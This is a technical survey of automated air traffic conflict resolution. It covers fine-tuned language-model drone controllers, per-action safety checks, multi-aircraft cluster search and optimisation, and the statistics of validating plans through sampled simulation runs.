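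In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained Qwen-Math-7B to control delivery drones by speeding up, slowing down or holding speed. The model learned to copy the actions that a rule-based program had labelled as correct in simulated situations. Its accuracy on new situations rose from 27 to 88 per cent. The researchers then let it control 10 of the 25 to 30 drones in each BlueSky scenario and applied its actions without a check, while the rule-based program controlled the rest. Success in the table is the share of the model's drones that finished without a near mid-air collision.

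| Scenario | Success before fine-tuning | Success after | Near collisions per episode before | Near collisions per episode after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 77% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 20% | 62% | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| C | 5% | 52% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The success rates are well below 88 per cent because each drone makes many decisions. If errors were independent, a drone would match the rules ten times in a row only 28 per cent of the time. Many mismatches do no harm, but some may put the drone in a situation the training data did not cover. A second model, which learned from rewards instead of copying labels, did worse, with success rates of 57, 27 and 42 per cent. The researchers leave a comparison with rule-based methods to future work, so it is unclear whether the language model improves on the rules it copied.

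### What a check on each action catches and misses

None of these air traffic experiments enforced a separation check on the learned planner's proposals before they reached the traffic, so their failure rates apply to unchecked proposals. A check would have turned many of the losses of separation into rejected proposals, and safety would then have depended on what the system did after rejecting them.

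Checking each action catches any that would lead to a loss of separation within the look-ahead time. This would have stopped the Delft verifier from sending two aircraft climbing towards each other, provided the rollout included any level changes still in progress. If several aircraft choose actions at once, as in Brittain and colleagues' system, the check has to simulate the new actions together, because two turns that are each safe alone may bring the aircraft into conflict.

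Each action in a series can pass a safety check, and the series can still lead to a situation with no safe action left. Suppose a planner controls only aircraft A, and a program checks each action two minutes ahead. A turns onto a track between B and C, which are flying 6 NM to either side in the same direction and at the same speed and level. Other aircraft occupy the levels directly above and below. D is 60 NM ahead on A's new track, flying towards A at the same level and closing at 16 NM a minute.

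The turn passes, because D is still 28 NM away when the rollout ends. A minute later, continuing straight ahead also passes, with D 12 NM away at the end of the rollout. After another minute, continuing fails because A and D will lose separation in 1.4 minutes. Turning left would bring A too close to B, turning right too close to C, and climbing or descending too close to the aircraft above or below. A four-minute check at the start would have rejected the first turn.

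Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, use the term "leaky corner" for a situation in which each pair of aircraft could avoid each other if they were alone, but no action keeps every pair safe at once. They combine a learned policy for drones and air taxis with a filter that corrects unsafe actions instead of rejecting them. Because the filter may not be able to resolve leaky corners, they train the policy to stay out of regions where these can arise. When several aircraft do come close, the filter deals with the most urgent pair first.

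A longer look-ahead also requires assuming what the planner will do later. If the simulation assumes no further instructions, it may reject a good plan because the plan's second step is missing. If it includes the planner's later actions, it has to run the learned model again at each simulated step, and the model's actual choices may differ from the simulated ones.

Even a short check can reject a useful first step. If a conflict requires a 70-degree turn and the policy works in 10-degree steps, the first step on its own still ends in a loss of separation. Carvell and colleagues combine such steps into a single instruction before issuing it, so a check could test the whole turn. Xue and colleagues found a similar problem in training. When no single turn could prevent a loss of separation, GPT-2 often issued no turn, so they added a small reward for turns that at least increased the distance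 between aircraft.

### What happens after a rejection

After a rejection, the system can return the error to the model and prompt it for another plan. The NASA translator is designed to do this: one component checks for malformed commands, BlueSky returns any error message, and the model tries again up to a preset number of times. Xue and colleagues left the optional components out of their tests to save time, so the translator's accuracy of 71 per cent does not show how much they help. A syntax check would also not catch a correctly written command that causes a collision.

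*AURORA* (2026) describes a system that builds simulations of road vehicles and drones from written requests. The system checks whether the simulation meets each requirement, traces any failure to the part of the scenario that caused it and makes a limited repair there. An air traffic check could give the model similarly detailed feedback by reporting that A's descent causes a loss of separation with C after 8.6 minutes. That would identify the aircraft and instruction to reconsider. But a growing record of failed plans might confuse the model, as its own earlier replies did in the radio experiment.

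BluebirdDT simulates a single sector at 50 times real time, so a ten-minute rollout takes 12 seconds. If the language model needs another 8 seconds to write each plan, five attempts take 100 seconds, during which two head-on airliners close by about 27 NM. There is enough time for this if the planner starts 8 minutes before the predicted loss of separation, but not if it starts 2 minutes before.

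Extra attempts also help less than they would if failures were independent. They come from the same model and concern the same traffic, so whatever made the first one fail may affect the others. With independent failures and a 90 per cent pass rate, three attempts in a row would fail only once in a thousand cases. Many retries also raise the risk that a plan passes because of an error in the check.

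When the retries run out, the system needs a default action, because the original conflict remains. One option is to hold in reserve a plan that has passed simulation while the model looks for a better one. For example, the planner might have a safe descent for A that can wait three minutes, and spend two minutes looking for a turn that uses less fuel. If every turn fails, it can simulate the descent again with the latest traffic and issue it if it still passes. If no plan has passed, a rule-based planner or a controller has to take over. A controller needs time to understand the situation, so the retries should stop several minutes before the predicted loss of separation.

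## Why clusters of aircraft defeat repair one pair at a time

A cluster is a group of aircraft linked by conflicts. If A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C stay far apart. Any change to B's path affects both conflicts, so a planner that repairs only the conflict between A and B may worsen the one between B and C.

According to *A traffic complexity approach through cluster analysis*, researchers first defined clusters in the mid-1990s. Many automation projects ignored clusters and failed in tests with real traffic because they could not handle complex conflicts.

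### How clusters grow with traffic

SKYbrary describes conflicts of three or more aircraft as rare, but they increase faster than two-aircraft conflicts as traffic grows. *ATC Taskload Inherent to the Geometry of Stochastic 4-D Trajectory Flows* (2011) models two streams of aircraft that cross inside a zone with room for only one aircraft at a time. Aircraft arrive at random, so the number in the zone follows a Poisson distribution. If c aircraft would otherwise be in the zone at once, at least c − 1 of them need a delay or a new path, not counting secondary conflicts.

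Suppose each aircraft takes 75 seconds to cross the zone, which is 10 NM at 8 NM a minute. The model gives these chances of finding several aircraft there at a random moment:

| Aircraft in the zone | 24 arrivals an hour | 48 arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 9.0% | 26.4% |
| Three or more | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Four or more | 0.2% | 1.9% |

Doubling the traffic makes a group of at least two aircraft about three times as likely and a group of at least four about eleven times as likely. Real figures should be lower, because controllers space aircraft out before they reach a busy crossing.

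*Disjunctive linear separation conditions and mixed-integer formulations for aircraft conflict resolution* (Dias, Hijazi and Rey, 2019) describes tests in which aircraft start at the same level around a circle with a radius of 200 NM and fly roughly towards the middle. Ten aircraft produced an average of 3.1 conflicts, 20 produced 13.1 and 40 produced 59.3. The share of pairs in conflict stayed at 7 to 8 per cent, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft.

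The average number of conflicts per aircraft therefore rose from 0.6 to 3. Members of a random network form small, separate groups when they average 0.6 links each, but about 94 per cent belong to a single group when they average three. Aircraft converging on one area are an extreme case, but they show how separate conflicts can merge into one large problem when traffic rises.

### Why resolution is harder than detection

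Detecting the conflicts among n aircraft takes n(n − 1)/2 pair tests, so eight aircraft need only 28. Resolving them is harder because the choice made for one pair can affect the others.

Seen from A, a conflicting aircraft B can pass on either of two sides. Dias and colleagues represent this choice with one yes/no variable for each pair. With two options per pair, the number of possible patterns is 2 to the power of the number of pairs:

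| Aircraft | Pairs to test | Passing patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 28 | About 268 million |
| 10 | 45 | About 35 trillion |

Medioni (1995) counts the options slightly differently, defining a configuration by which aircraft of each pair reaches their crossing point first and whether each aircraft turns left or right. The choice of turn doubles the count for every aircraft, so five aircraft have up to 32,768 configurations and eight have up to about 69 billion.

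Once a program has chosen a pattern, the remaining calculation is much easier. In Medioni's method it is a linear optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly. Choosing the pattern is harder because a planner usually can't get from one to another through a series of small, safe changes. Suppose A passes safely in front of B and the planner wants it to pass behind. If it delays A a little at a time, A first comes too close to B, then collides with it, and passes safely behind only after further delay. A search that accepts only small, safe changes therefore can't move A behind B. *A traffic complexity approach through cluster analysis* describes the safe solutions for a cluster as many unconnected sets, and a planner can't know beforehand which set contains the best solution.

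A problem can have a large number of possible patterns and still be easy to solve. Twenty names can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, yet a computer sorts them instantly. The best-known formal results concern robots that move along a network. Yu and LaValle proved in 2013 that finding the quickest joint plan for such robots is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Finding any workable plan is much easier, but neither result carries over directly to air traffic because airliners, unlike these robots, cannot stop and wait.

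### An example that needs four moves

Suppose aircraft A and B will meet at a crossing at flight level 350 (35,000 feet). C will be at the same crossing at level 340, D at 330 and E at 320. Level 310 is free. Other traffic blocks every climb and turn, and each move lowers one aircraft by one level.

A planner that repairs one pair at a time might proceed like this:

1. A descends to 340, where it conflicts with C.
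2. C descends to 330, where it conflicts with D.
3. D descends to 320, where it conflicts with E.
4. E descends to 310, and no conflicts remain.

A search limited to three changes, like Mallard's, stops after the third and returns no plan. Choosing different aircraft does not help, because the five aircraft need five different levels, from 350 down to 310, and reaching those levels from the starting position takes a total descent of four levels. At one level per move, every solution takes at least four moves. For example, A could descend to 310 by itself, but that would also take four moves.

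A limit of four solves this case but fails if one more aircraft occupies level 310, and any higher limit fails when the stack is tall enough. Allowing larger descents would help more, since A could then descend to 310 in one move if it had time before the crossing.

The search also finds the moves in a poor order for issuing them. If the planner clears A first and the radio then fails, A conflicts with C instead of B. If it clears E first, then D, C and A, each aircraft moves into a level that is already free, and the original conflict between A and B is the only one until A moves.

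### How a planner can hide solutions from itself

Some planners avoid the combinatorial problem by giving the aircraft a fixed order of priority. The first aircraft gets its preferred path, and each later one has to avoid those before it. This is fast, but it can miss solutions in which several aircraft share the maneuvering.

Suppose A and B fly head-on at the same level, and each has room to move 3 NM to its right. If A has priority, it stays on its line, B moves 3 NM, and they pass too close. Giving B priority has the same result. If both move, they pass 6 NM apart. Trying every order of priority would not find this plan, because in every order one aircraft keeps its preferred path. Mallard handles this case well because its first strategy for head-on aircraft moves both of them.

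Working on the earliest pair can also waste moves. Suppose A conflicts with B, C and D, which do not conflict with one another. If the planner moves B, then C, then D, it makes three changes when changing A alone might have been enough. *From Single Aircraft to Communities* (2022) proposes showing controllers which aircraft form linked groups. If one aircraft must be delayed, the controller can then choose it from the group instead of choosing one whose conflict is easy to solve.

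Changes that a planner can't reverse can also block a repair. Mallard's rule against reversing a sideways move can rule out the only gap past another aircraft, but the search can still backtrack while the plan exists only in the computer. Once the plan is committed, an aircraft sent to the right is already flying that way and may be unable to reach a gap on the left.

Stopping at the first safe plan can cause another conflict later. Suppose A can avoid B either by descending to the last free level or by making a small turn, and both plans pass the check. If the planner tries descents first, A takes the level, and two minutes later an aircraft that needs it enters the sector. The domino effect parameter would count the extra conflict after a simulation, but it can't rank the two plans in advance. A planner could collect several safe plans and choose the one that leaves the most levels and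 turns available, though the search would take longer.

### Planning for the whole cluster with optimisation

Joint methods choose the paths of all the aircraft together. Allignol, Barnier and colleagues (2013) observe in *A New Framework for Solving En-Route Conflicts* that researchers have modelled the problem in many ways, usually to suit the tools they planned to use. Each method's results therefore depend on what its model leaves out.

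Dias and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, which here combines yes/no variables for the passing pattern with continuous variables for each aircraft's speed and heading. Aircraft could turn by up to 30 degrees, slow down by up to 6 per cent or speed up by up to 3 per cent. The program looks for the plan with the smallest total deviation and tries to prove that no other plan is appreciably better. In the table, "solved" means that it did both within the 10-minute time limit for each level.

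| Traffic | Aircraft | Average time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heading for one point | 8 | 3 s | Yes |
| All heading for one point | 10 | 72 s | Yes |
| All heading for one point | 11 | 600 s | No |
| Two crossing streams | 30 | 42 s | Yes |
| Grid of crossing streams | 60 | 125 s | Yes |
| Roughly towards the centre, one level | 20 | 0.3 s | 100% |
| Roughly towards the centre, one level | 30 | 135 s | 97% |
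| Roughly towards the centre, one level | 40 | 516 s | 28% |
| Roughly towards the centre, three levels | 100 | 3.3 min | 100% |

The number of aircraft is a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve. A problem with 60 aircraft in orderly streams took less time to solve than one with 11 aircraft heading for the same point, where every pair conflicts at the same moment. Pelegrín and Cerulli call that arrangement very unrealistic but useful for finding the limits of a method.

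The tests also show how differently the time needed for detection and resolution grows as aircraft are added. With 15 aircraft heading for one point, the program took 0.9 seconds to check all 105 pairs and find which ones its allowed turns and speed changes could separate. It then ran out of time trying to solve for all 15 aircraft together. It had found a plan, but could not rule out another that scored about a quarter as much on the measure it was minimizing.

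Finding a safe plan can be far easier than proving it is the best. If ten aircraft all turn right by 2.4 degrees at the edge of the circle, they miss the centre and neighbouring aircraft pass 5.2 NM apart. This rule requires no search. Repairing one pair at a time would not find it within Mallard's limit of three repairs, because those repairs can change at most six of the ten aircraft, and the other four would still meet at the centre.

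### What the optimisation leaves out

In the model, every aircraft changes course at the same instant and then flies straight at constant speed, with no forecasting errors. But a controller has to give instructions one at a time. If each message and readback takes ten seconds, instructing ten aircraft takes 100 seconds, during which an airliner covers 13 NM. By then the planned turns no longer fit the aircraft's positions.

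Level changes are also instantaneous in the model, and an aircraft can move only to a neighbouring level. Such moves are enough to solve the stacked example, because the program assigns new levels to A, C, D and E together and has no limit on the number of moves. But the program does not check the descents, so a forward simulation would still have to test them.

Most joint methods also leave out how aircraft return to their routes. *A two-stage algorithm for aircraft conflict resolution with trajectory recovery* (Dias, Rahme and Rey, 2020) adds this as a second stage. The first stage finds safe headings and speeds, and the second finds when each aircraft can turn back. For each pair, the second stage has to cover both the period when only one aircraft has turned back and the period when both have, since a new conflict can arise in either. The first stage fixes the avoiding turns before the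 second begins, so the method may miss a plan with slightly larger turns and a much earlier return.

Kent and colleagues argue that optimisation in general is often too slow for dense sectors. They add that it can produce safe trajectories that look erratic to controllers and are hard to express in standard radio phrases.

### Other joint methods

Evolutionary search does not prove that a plan is the best, and a safe plan may exist even if the search finds none. In Medioni's version, the program starts with a population of configurations, and a linear optimiser calculates the best trajectories for each. The program keeps and recombines the better configurations over many rounds. It can jump between unconnected sets of solutions because changing one yes/no choice may turn "A passes first" into "B passes first" without testing the colliding plans in between.

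*Cluster & Disperse* (2025) focuses on flight levels. Its method gives each flight a tentative level, identifies the clusters that form on those levels, and tries to spread the clustered aircraft over other levels where they fit better. It can also respect limits on which levels an aircraft may use. Like evolutionary search, the method is a heuristic, which means it often works but does not guarantee a solution.

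Conflict-based search comes from planning for groups of robots. It starts with the best path for each robot alone and finds a conflict between two robots. It then splits the search into two branches, each barring one of the two robots from the disputed place at the time of the conflict. Every safe plan satisfies at least one of these restrictions, so the split loses no solutions. Mallard's strategies don't guarantee this, because a safe plan may require a manoeuvre that is not on Mallard's list.

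The standard version has no fixed depth limit and always continues with the best-scoring branch, so it would find the four-move solution in the stacked example. But the number of branches can double with every conflict. The standard version also divides space and time into steps and lets robots wait in place. A version for airliners would have to replace waiting with speed changes, detours or holding patterns, which take up much more space.

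Roundabout manoeuvres avoid most of the search by giving every aircraft the same rule. Each aircraft joins a common circle, flies around it in the same direction as the others and leaves towards its destination. Platzer and Clarke published formal proofs for manoeuvres of this kind in 2009. A proof covers every starting position that meets its conditions, while a rollout tests only one. But the conditions are strict, requiring the aircraft to fly ideal curves at the same level and agree on the circle before they enter it.

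A roundabout also needs a lot of room. An airliner flying 8 NM a minute with a 25-degree bank turns in a circle with a radius of about 7.2 NM. At most eight aircraft can fit on that circle while staying at least 5 NM apart. All other traffic at that level must stay at least 12.2 NM from the centre, so the manoeuvre can create new conflicts in a busy sector.

### Plan-and-Avoid and its one-second limit

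*Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) makes the problem smaller by fixing one aircraft's path. In the paper's tests, a light aircraft has lost its engine and has to glide to a landing. The program plans the glide, then changes the paths of any aircraft in the way. Those aircraft can wait on the ground, change speed or altitude, fly a longer path, or divert to a holding point.

For each airborne aircraft, the program searches for the last four options in parallel and stops each search after one second. It then chooses the least disruptive option that works. The researchers simulated more than 900 forced landings in recorded traffic around Washington, D.C. The program found a solution for all 575 conflicts, and planning, messages and advice together never took more than 5.7 seconds. With 15 seconds per search instead of one, it chose fewer diversions and more path extensions,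 but the overall mix changed little.

Part of this success comes from the type of cluster. Every conflict involved the gliding aircraft, and none of the main planner's glide paths conflicted with more than four others. In 157 of the 575 cases, the other aircraft had not taken off and could wait. Of the 418 airborne cases, 103 (nearly a quarter) needed a diversion, the most disruptive option.

The program also handles the other aircraft one after another. If it finds no solution for one, it marks the conflict as unresolved and continues with the next aircraft, without reconsidering its earlier choices. A new path has to keep its aircraft clear of the glider, but for all other pairs it only has to avoid making the risk worse, so two aircraft that were already too close may stay that way. The 575 successes therefore don't show that the whole airspace was free of conflicts. The tests also use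 a separation standard designed for collision avoidance, not the en-route minima.

Tekaslan and colleagues compared the planned separation with the separation in a more detailed simulation of how the aircraft move. The two landings they present include one path extension, one altitude change and one diversion. The distances agreed closely, with small differences while the aircraft responded to instructions. This is encouraging for a plan made in a second, but three manoeuvres are a small sample, and none was a speed change, the most common solution in the main test.

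### When the check rejects every plan

In the stacked example, even a perfectly accurate simulation check rejects every plan with three moves or fewer, so A and B keep flying towards each other.

A planner may fail to find a safe plan because none exists with the manoeuvres it is allowed to use, because it reached its depth limit, or because it ran out of time. Mallard's fallback treats all three failures alike, but they need different responses. In the first case, the planner needs more options, such as a level borrowed from a neighbouring sector. In the second it needs a deeper search, and in the third it needs a faster search or an earlier start. The pair test of Dias and colleagues can identify some cases where no safe plan exists in under a second, by showing that no allowed turn or speed change separates a particular pair.

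A safety score that counts only unsafe clearances would miss these failures, because a planner that issued no clearances would get a perfect score. Tests also have to record how often the planner finds a plan in time, separately for clusters of two, three, four and more aircraft.

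## Simulating uncertainty, and what a number of clean runs proves

A single rollout tests a plan against one forecast of the wind, the climb rates and the pilots' reactions. If the forecast is wrong, a plan that passed may still end in a loss of separation. A planner can reduce this risk by simulating the plan many times, varying these quantities between runs.

### From one rollout to many

Suppose aircraft A is at 31,000 feet and the planner wants to clear it to 35,000, through the level of aircraft B, which is cruising at 33,000. The two will come within 5 NM of each other 3 minutes after the clearance. By then A must have climbed 3,000 feet to be 1,000 feet above B. If the pilot starts the climb after 40 seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, A is high enough after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. In a rollout with those values, the plan passes with 20 seconds to spare.

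Now suppose that any response time from 20 to 60 seconds is equally likely, and so is any climb rate from 1,320 to 1,680 feet per minute. In about one case in ten, a late start and a slow climb combine to leave A too low, and the aircraft lose separation. A sampled check can reveal this:

1. Draw a wind error for the whole sector, and a climb or descent rate, a speed and a response time for each aircraft.
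2. Run a rollout with these values and the proposed clearances.
3. Record whether any two aircraft lose separation.
4. Repeat with new values, and accept the plan only if all the runs, or all but a permitted few, are clean.

BluebirdDT can supply most of these values from its models of past flights, and its simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand a clearance. Pepper and colleagues also have the twin move aircraft with a "true" wind while the planner receives only a forecast. This is useful for testing a planner offline, but in live traffic nobody knows the true wind in advance, so the check has to sample plausible errors around the forecast.

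Mallard's design includes sampled variations of this kind, and Kent and colleagues want it to accept only plans that stay safe in every variation. They do not say how many variations it runs, although the strength of the evidence depends on that number.

### Which errors cause losses of separation

Lauderdale and colleagues tested how forecast errors make a detector miss conflicts. They also measured how many losses of separation result when a planner acts on a wrong forecast. Their simulation used two copies of each aircraft's equations of motion, one to move the aircraft and the other, with a deliberate error added, to produce the forecasts.

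Forty-two simulations with the Autoresolver switched on used three hours of peak traffic across the United States. Some of them used perfect forecasts for comparison. The program kept its usual limits of 8 and 12 minutes and added 1 NM to the horizontal minimum when checking for conflicts. Resolutions had to clear other aircraft by up to 2 NM more.

Without any resolutions, the traffic produced more than 1,800 losses of separation. With resolutions and perfect forecasts, about 25 remained, all involving aircraft that were already about to lose separation when they entered the simulation. The table shows the results for the largest errors of each kind.

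| Error in the forecast | Size | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 25 |
| Wind strength | 25% too strong | About 50 |
| Cruising speed | Up to 5% | Similar to wind |
| Fuel weight | Up to 20% | Fewer than wind |
| Start of the pilot's manoeuvre | 20–60 s for level and speed changes, 25–105 s for turns | About 50 |
| Descent speed | Up to 10% | Over 110 |
| Top of descent | Up to about 10 NM | About 120 |

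Even with the worst errors, the system prevented more than 90 per cent of the losses. As in the detection tests, the two descent errors did the most harm, because they put aircraft at the wrong height and all the extra margins were horizontal. With errors in descent speed, the detector still missed over 5 per cent of conflicts one or two minutes before they occurred. Lauderdale and colleagues recommend adding a vertical margin.

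Wind errors caused few losses, but a 25 per cent error raised the total delay from about 750 minutes to more than 1,600, as the planner moved more aircraft. Using the largest resolution margin raised the delay to over 2,600 minutes and barely changed the number of losses.

A sampled check should therefore vary the start and speed of descents before it uses computing time to vary aircraft weight. The experiments probably understate the problem in one respect, because a real forecast contains all six errors at once.

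### Margins, conflict probabilities and reachable sets

A wider margin is the cheapest protection because it needs only one rollout. Its weakness is that the same 2 NM may be generous for one pair of aircraft and too little for another. Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, offer an alternative that accounts for how uncertain each forecast is. They treat position errors as normally distributed and calculate the probability of a conflict directly. For two aircraft in level flight at the same height, their result is equivalent to:

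P = Φ((5 − d)/σ) − Φ((−5 − d)/σ)

Here d is the predicted minimum distance in nautical miles (NM), σ is the standard deviation of the error in that distance, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The formula gives the chance that the actual minimum distance is less than 5 NM.

For cruising aircraft, Paielli and Erzberger use a typical error of 1 NM to the side of the track. The typical error along the track starts at zero and grows by 0.25 NM a minute, mainly because of the wind. If two aircraft cross at right angles at the same speed, t minutes from now, then σ² = 1 + (0.25t)². The formula gives these probabilities of a loss of separation:

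| Predicted minimum distance | 8 minutes ahead | 12 minutes ahead | 20 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 NM | 97% | 89% | 67% |
| 7 NM | 19% | 26% | 34% |
| 10 NM | 1% | 6% | 16% |

A pair predicted to pass 7 NM apart would satisfy a check with a 2 NM margin, but with these errors it has a 19 per cent chance of losing separation even at 8 minutes. Wind forecasts better than those of the mid-1990s would lower that chance.

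The formula is also fast. It took less than 0.6 milliseconds per pair on a 1990s workstation, while BluebirdDT takes 12 seconds to simulate ten minutes of traffic in a sector. Paielli and Erzberger compared the formula with a million random simulations for each of 72 encounters, and the largest difference was 1.8 percentage points. *Probability estimation in aircraft conflict detection*, by Seyedi Pour, Nobahari and Prandini, presents a later method that calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability, so the user knows how accurate the estimate is.

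The formula is fast because it assumes that both aircraft keep a constant velocity while they are close, so it does not suit an aircraft that turns or changes speed then. Climbs and descents require a more complicated calculation. Sampled rollouts can include all of these, along with late responses and later clearances, but each answer takes many runs.

A planner also has to decide what probability of conflict is low enough. Paielli and Erzberger point out that reducing it to zero would be grossly inefficient, and they accept some risk because controllers would catch the remaining conflicts. A planner that works without a controller would need a stricter limit.

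Reachable sets represent uncertainty without probabilities. Each set contains every position an aircraft could occupy at a given time if its speed, climb rate and response time stay within stated limits. The planner accepts a plan only if no allowed combination of positions infringes the separation minima.

In the example with A and B, the worst allowed case is a 60-second delay followed by a climb at 1,320 feet per minute. After 3 minutes, A is at 33,640 feet, only 640 feet above B, so the test rejects the plan. The test would also reject the plan if A had 15 more seconds, although the chance of a loss of separation would then be only about one in 1,600. In a busy sector, such false rejections can rule out every available plan.

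The guarantee also holds only within the limits. If A climbs at 1,200 feet per minute, it leaves the reachable set and the proof no longer applies. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar trade-off between formal verification and sampling. Verification can prove that a mathematical model contains no failures, but often only for a simplified system. Sampling works with detailed simulators but cannot prove that failures are absent.

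### What 100 clean runs prove

If a plan has a probability p of failing in each run, it passes N independent runs with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with N clean runs, set this expression equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and applies it to samples of more than 30.

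After 100 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure probability is therefore 3 per cent. The actual probability may be far lower, or zero, but 100 runs cannot show that. A plan that fails 3 per cent of the time would still pass all 100 runs about once in 20 attempts. The limit is 26 per cent after 10 clean runs and 0.3 per cent after 1,000.

Requiring every run to be clean also rejects some good plans. A plan that fails in 1 per cent of futures passes all 100 runs only 37 per cent of the time. A planner could accept one failure in 100, but the upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 4.7 per cent. The planner needs more runs to tolerate an occasional failure and keep the same limit.

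The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator draws its values from the right distributions. If all 100 runs use the same wind forecast, they test the plan against only one forecast.

### Comparing clean runs with a safety target

According to *Quantitative Safety Levels*, Eurocontrol set a maximum probability of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one accident in 65 million flight hours, for commercial air transport accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes. An illustrative calculation in *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application* produced a target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is the same order of magnitude.

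The 3 per cent limit cannot be compared with this target directly. It applies to one plan, not one flight hour, and to a loss of separation, not an accident. Three quantities connect them:

accidents per flight hour = plans per flight hour × losses of separation per plan × accidents per loss of separation

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one plan per flight hour and that one loss of separation in 10,000 leads to an accident. The probability of a loss of separation would then have to stay below 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ per plan, even if the entire accident target were allotted to losses of separation. Showing this by sampling would take about 19,000 clean runs for each plan. At 12 seconds per run, that is more than two and a half days on one processor.

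If every loss of separation is counted as an accident, the number rises to 194 million runs. Some allowance for the difference is reasonable, because aircraft can pass within 5 NM of each other and still miss by miles. But ICAO does not count collision avoidance towards the safety of separation provision, which limits how much credit a planner can claim for later safety layers.

Sampling before each clearance is therefore better at removing plans with a substantial chance of failure than at proving that a plan meets the target. A hundred runs will almost certainly expose a plan that fails one time in ten, but they will very likely miss the problem in a plan that fails once in 10,000.

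### How search weakens the check

The 3/N rule applies to a plan chosen before the runs begin. A planner that keeps proposing plans until one passes gives bad plans many chances to pass by luck.

A plan with a 10 per cent chance of failure passes ten independent runs with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. If the planner tests 20 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − (1 − 0.35)²⁰ ≈ 99.98%

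If a planner tests 20 plans that each fail one time in ten, it will almost certainly find one with ten clean runs. Even if one of the 20 is perfectly safe and the rest still fail one time in ten, a planner that tests them in random order and accepts the first with ten clean runs will choose a bad plan 86 per cent of the time.

More runs help considerably. With 100 runs per plan, a given bad plan passes less than once in 30,000 attempts. If the planner tests up to K plans and gives each its own N runs, the upper limit of 3/N becomes approximately:

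ln(20K)/N

For 100 runs, the limit is 3 per cent for one plan, 6 per cent for 20 plans and 8 per cent for 156, the most that Mallard's published search can simulate. The limit rises slowly as the planner tries more plans, provided that it counts every plan it tried and draws new futures for each. If it reuses the same ten futures, it can keep adjusting a plan until the plan happens to work in those ten.

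### When the error is in the simulator

More runs do not help if the simulator is wrong. Suppose it overestimates how fast a certain type of aircraft climbs. A plan that needs one of those aircraft to climb fast will look safe in run after run, because every run contains the same mistake.

Such an error becomes more dangerous when the planner searches through many plans. Suppose the simulator wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 50, however many runs it performs. If the planner proposes one unsafe plan, the chance of accepting it is 2 per cent. If it works through 20 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is 33 per cent, and with 156 it is 96 per cent, assuming that the simulator's errors on different plans are independent. This happens even if the planner has no information about the simulator's errors, because it discards the unsafe plans that fail the check and keeps one that wrongly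 passes.

This problem is worse in clusters. With few aircraft, one of the first plans usually works, and the planner stops. In a cluster, the planner may reject dozens of plans before one passes, and that plan is more likely to have passed by mistake.

A similar problem arises in training. Pepper and colleagues warn that many machine-learning methods implicitly learn the exact trajectories of a simulator that has no random variation, and then perform poorly in real traffic. Adding random variation helps, but if the simulator's average climb rate is too high, a policy can still learn to rely on it.

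### Fresh samples, second models and wider margins

The simplest remedy for lucky samples is to test the chosen plan again with new ones. A planner could use ten runs per plan during the search and 100 new runs for the final choice. A plan that fails one time in ten would pass all 100 new runs less than once in 30,000 attempts. If the final choice fails and the planner returns to the search, the final test becomes part of the search. The planner then has to count every plan given the final test, because each one is another chance for an unsafe plan to pass by luck.

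Developers can use the same idea to test the whole procedure offline. They could collect 10,000 accepted plans from different traffic situations and run one new simulation of each. If none failed, the average failure probability of accepted plans would be below about 0.03 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This figure would account for the effect of the search, but not for errors in the simulator.

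Checking each plan with a second model can help catch errors in the simulator. If two models each pass one unsafe plan in 50, and their mistakes are independent, both pass only one in 2,500. The chance that at least one of 20 unsafe plans gets through falls from 33 to 0.8 per cent. Tekaslan and colleagues similarly compared plans from a simple model of aircraft motion with a more detailed simulation.

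The benefit of a second model depends on how much it differs from the first. BADA would be a poor second model for BluebirdDT, because both use the same energy equation and standard masses. A model built from other data by another team would be more likely to have different errors. Recorded flights also provide evidence, but they cannot show what would have happened under a clearance that nobody issued.

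Wider margins protect against errors of a known size, even if their direction is unknown. If the simulator overestimates A's climb rate by 200 feet per minute, the real aircraft is about 470 feet lower than the simulated one after 2 minutes and 20 seconds of climbing. A vertical margin of 500 feet covers that error. But a planner that minimizes delay will tend to choose plans that only just satisfy the margin, so most of the margin must be reserved for prediction errors.

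### Errors that all aircraft share

A wrong wind forecast affects every aircraft in the sector. Much of the error cancels out between neighbours flying the same way, but Paielli and Erzberger explain that less of it cancels out between crossing aircraft, because different components of the wind affect their progress. They leave the correlation between aircraft's wind errors out of their calculations.

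Suppose three eastbound aircraft are each predicted to pass 7 NM behind a different northbound one. All six fly at the same speed and level, and their routes cross at right angles. The wind from the west is 20 knots stronger than forecast. After 12 minutes the eastbound aircraft are 4 NM ahead of their predicted positions, while the northbound ones are roughly on time. Each pair's closest distance shrinks by 4/√2, or 2.8 NM, to only 4.2 NM. The spacing between the eastbound aircraft looks normal throughout.

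Shared errors make several failures more likely to happen together, though they do not necessarily make a failure more likely. Consider ten pairs of aircraft, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing separation. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one loss is 9.6 per cent, and three or more losses occur together about once in 9,000 cases. If one shared error determines all ten results, the chance of any loss is 1 per cent, but all ten pairs then lose separation at once.

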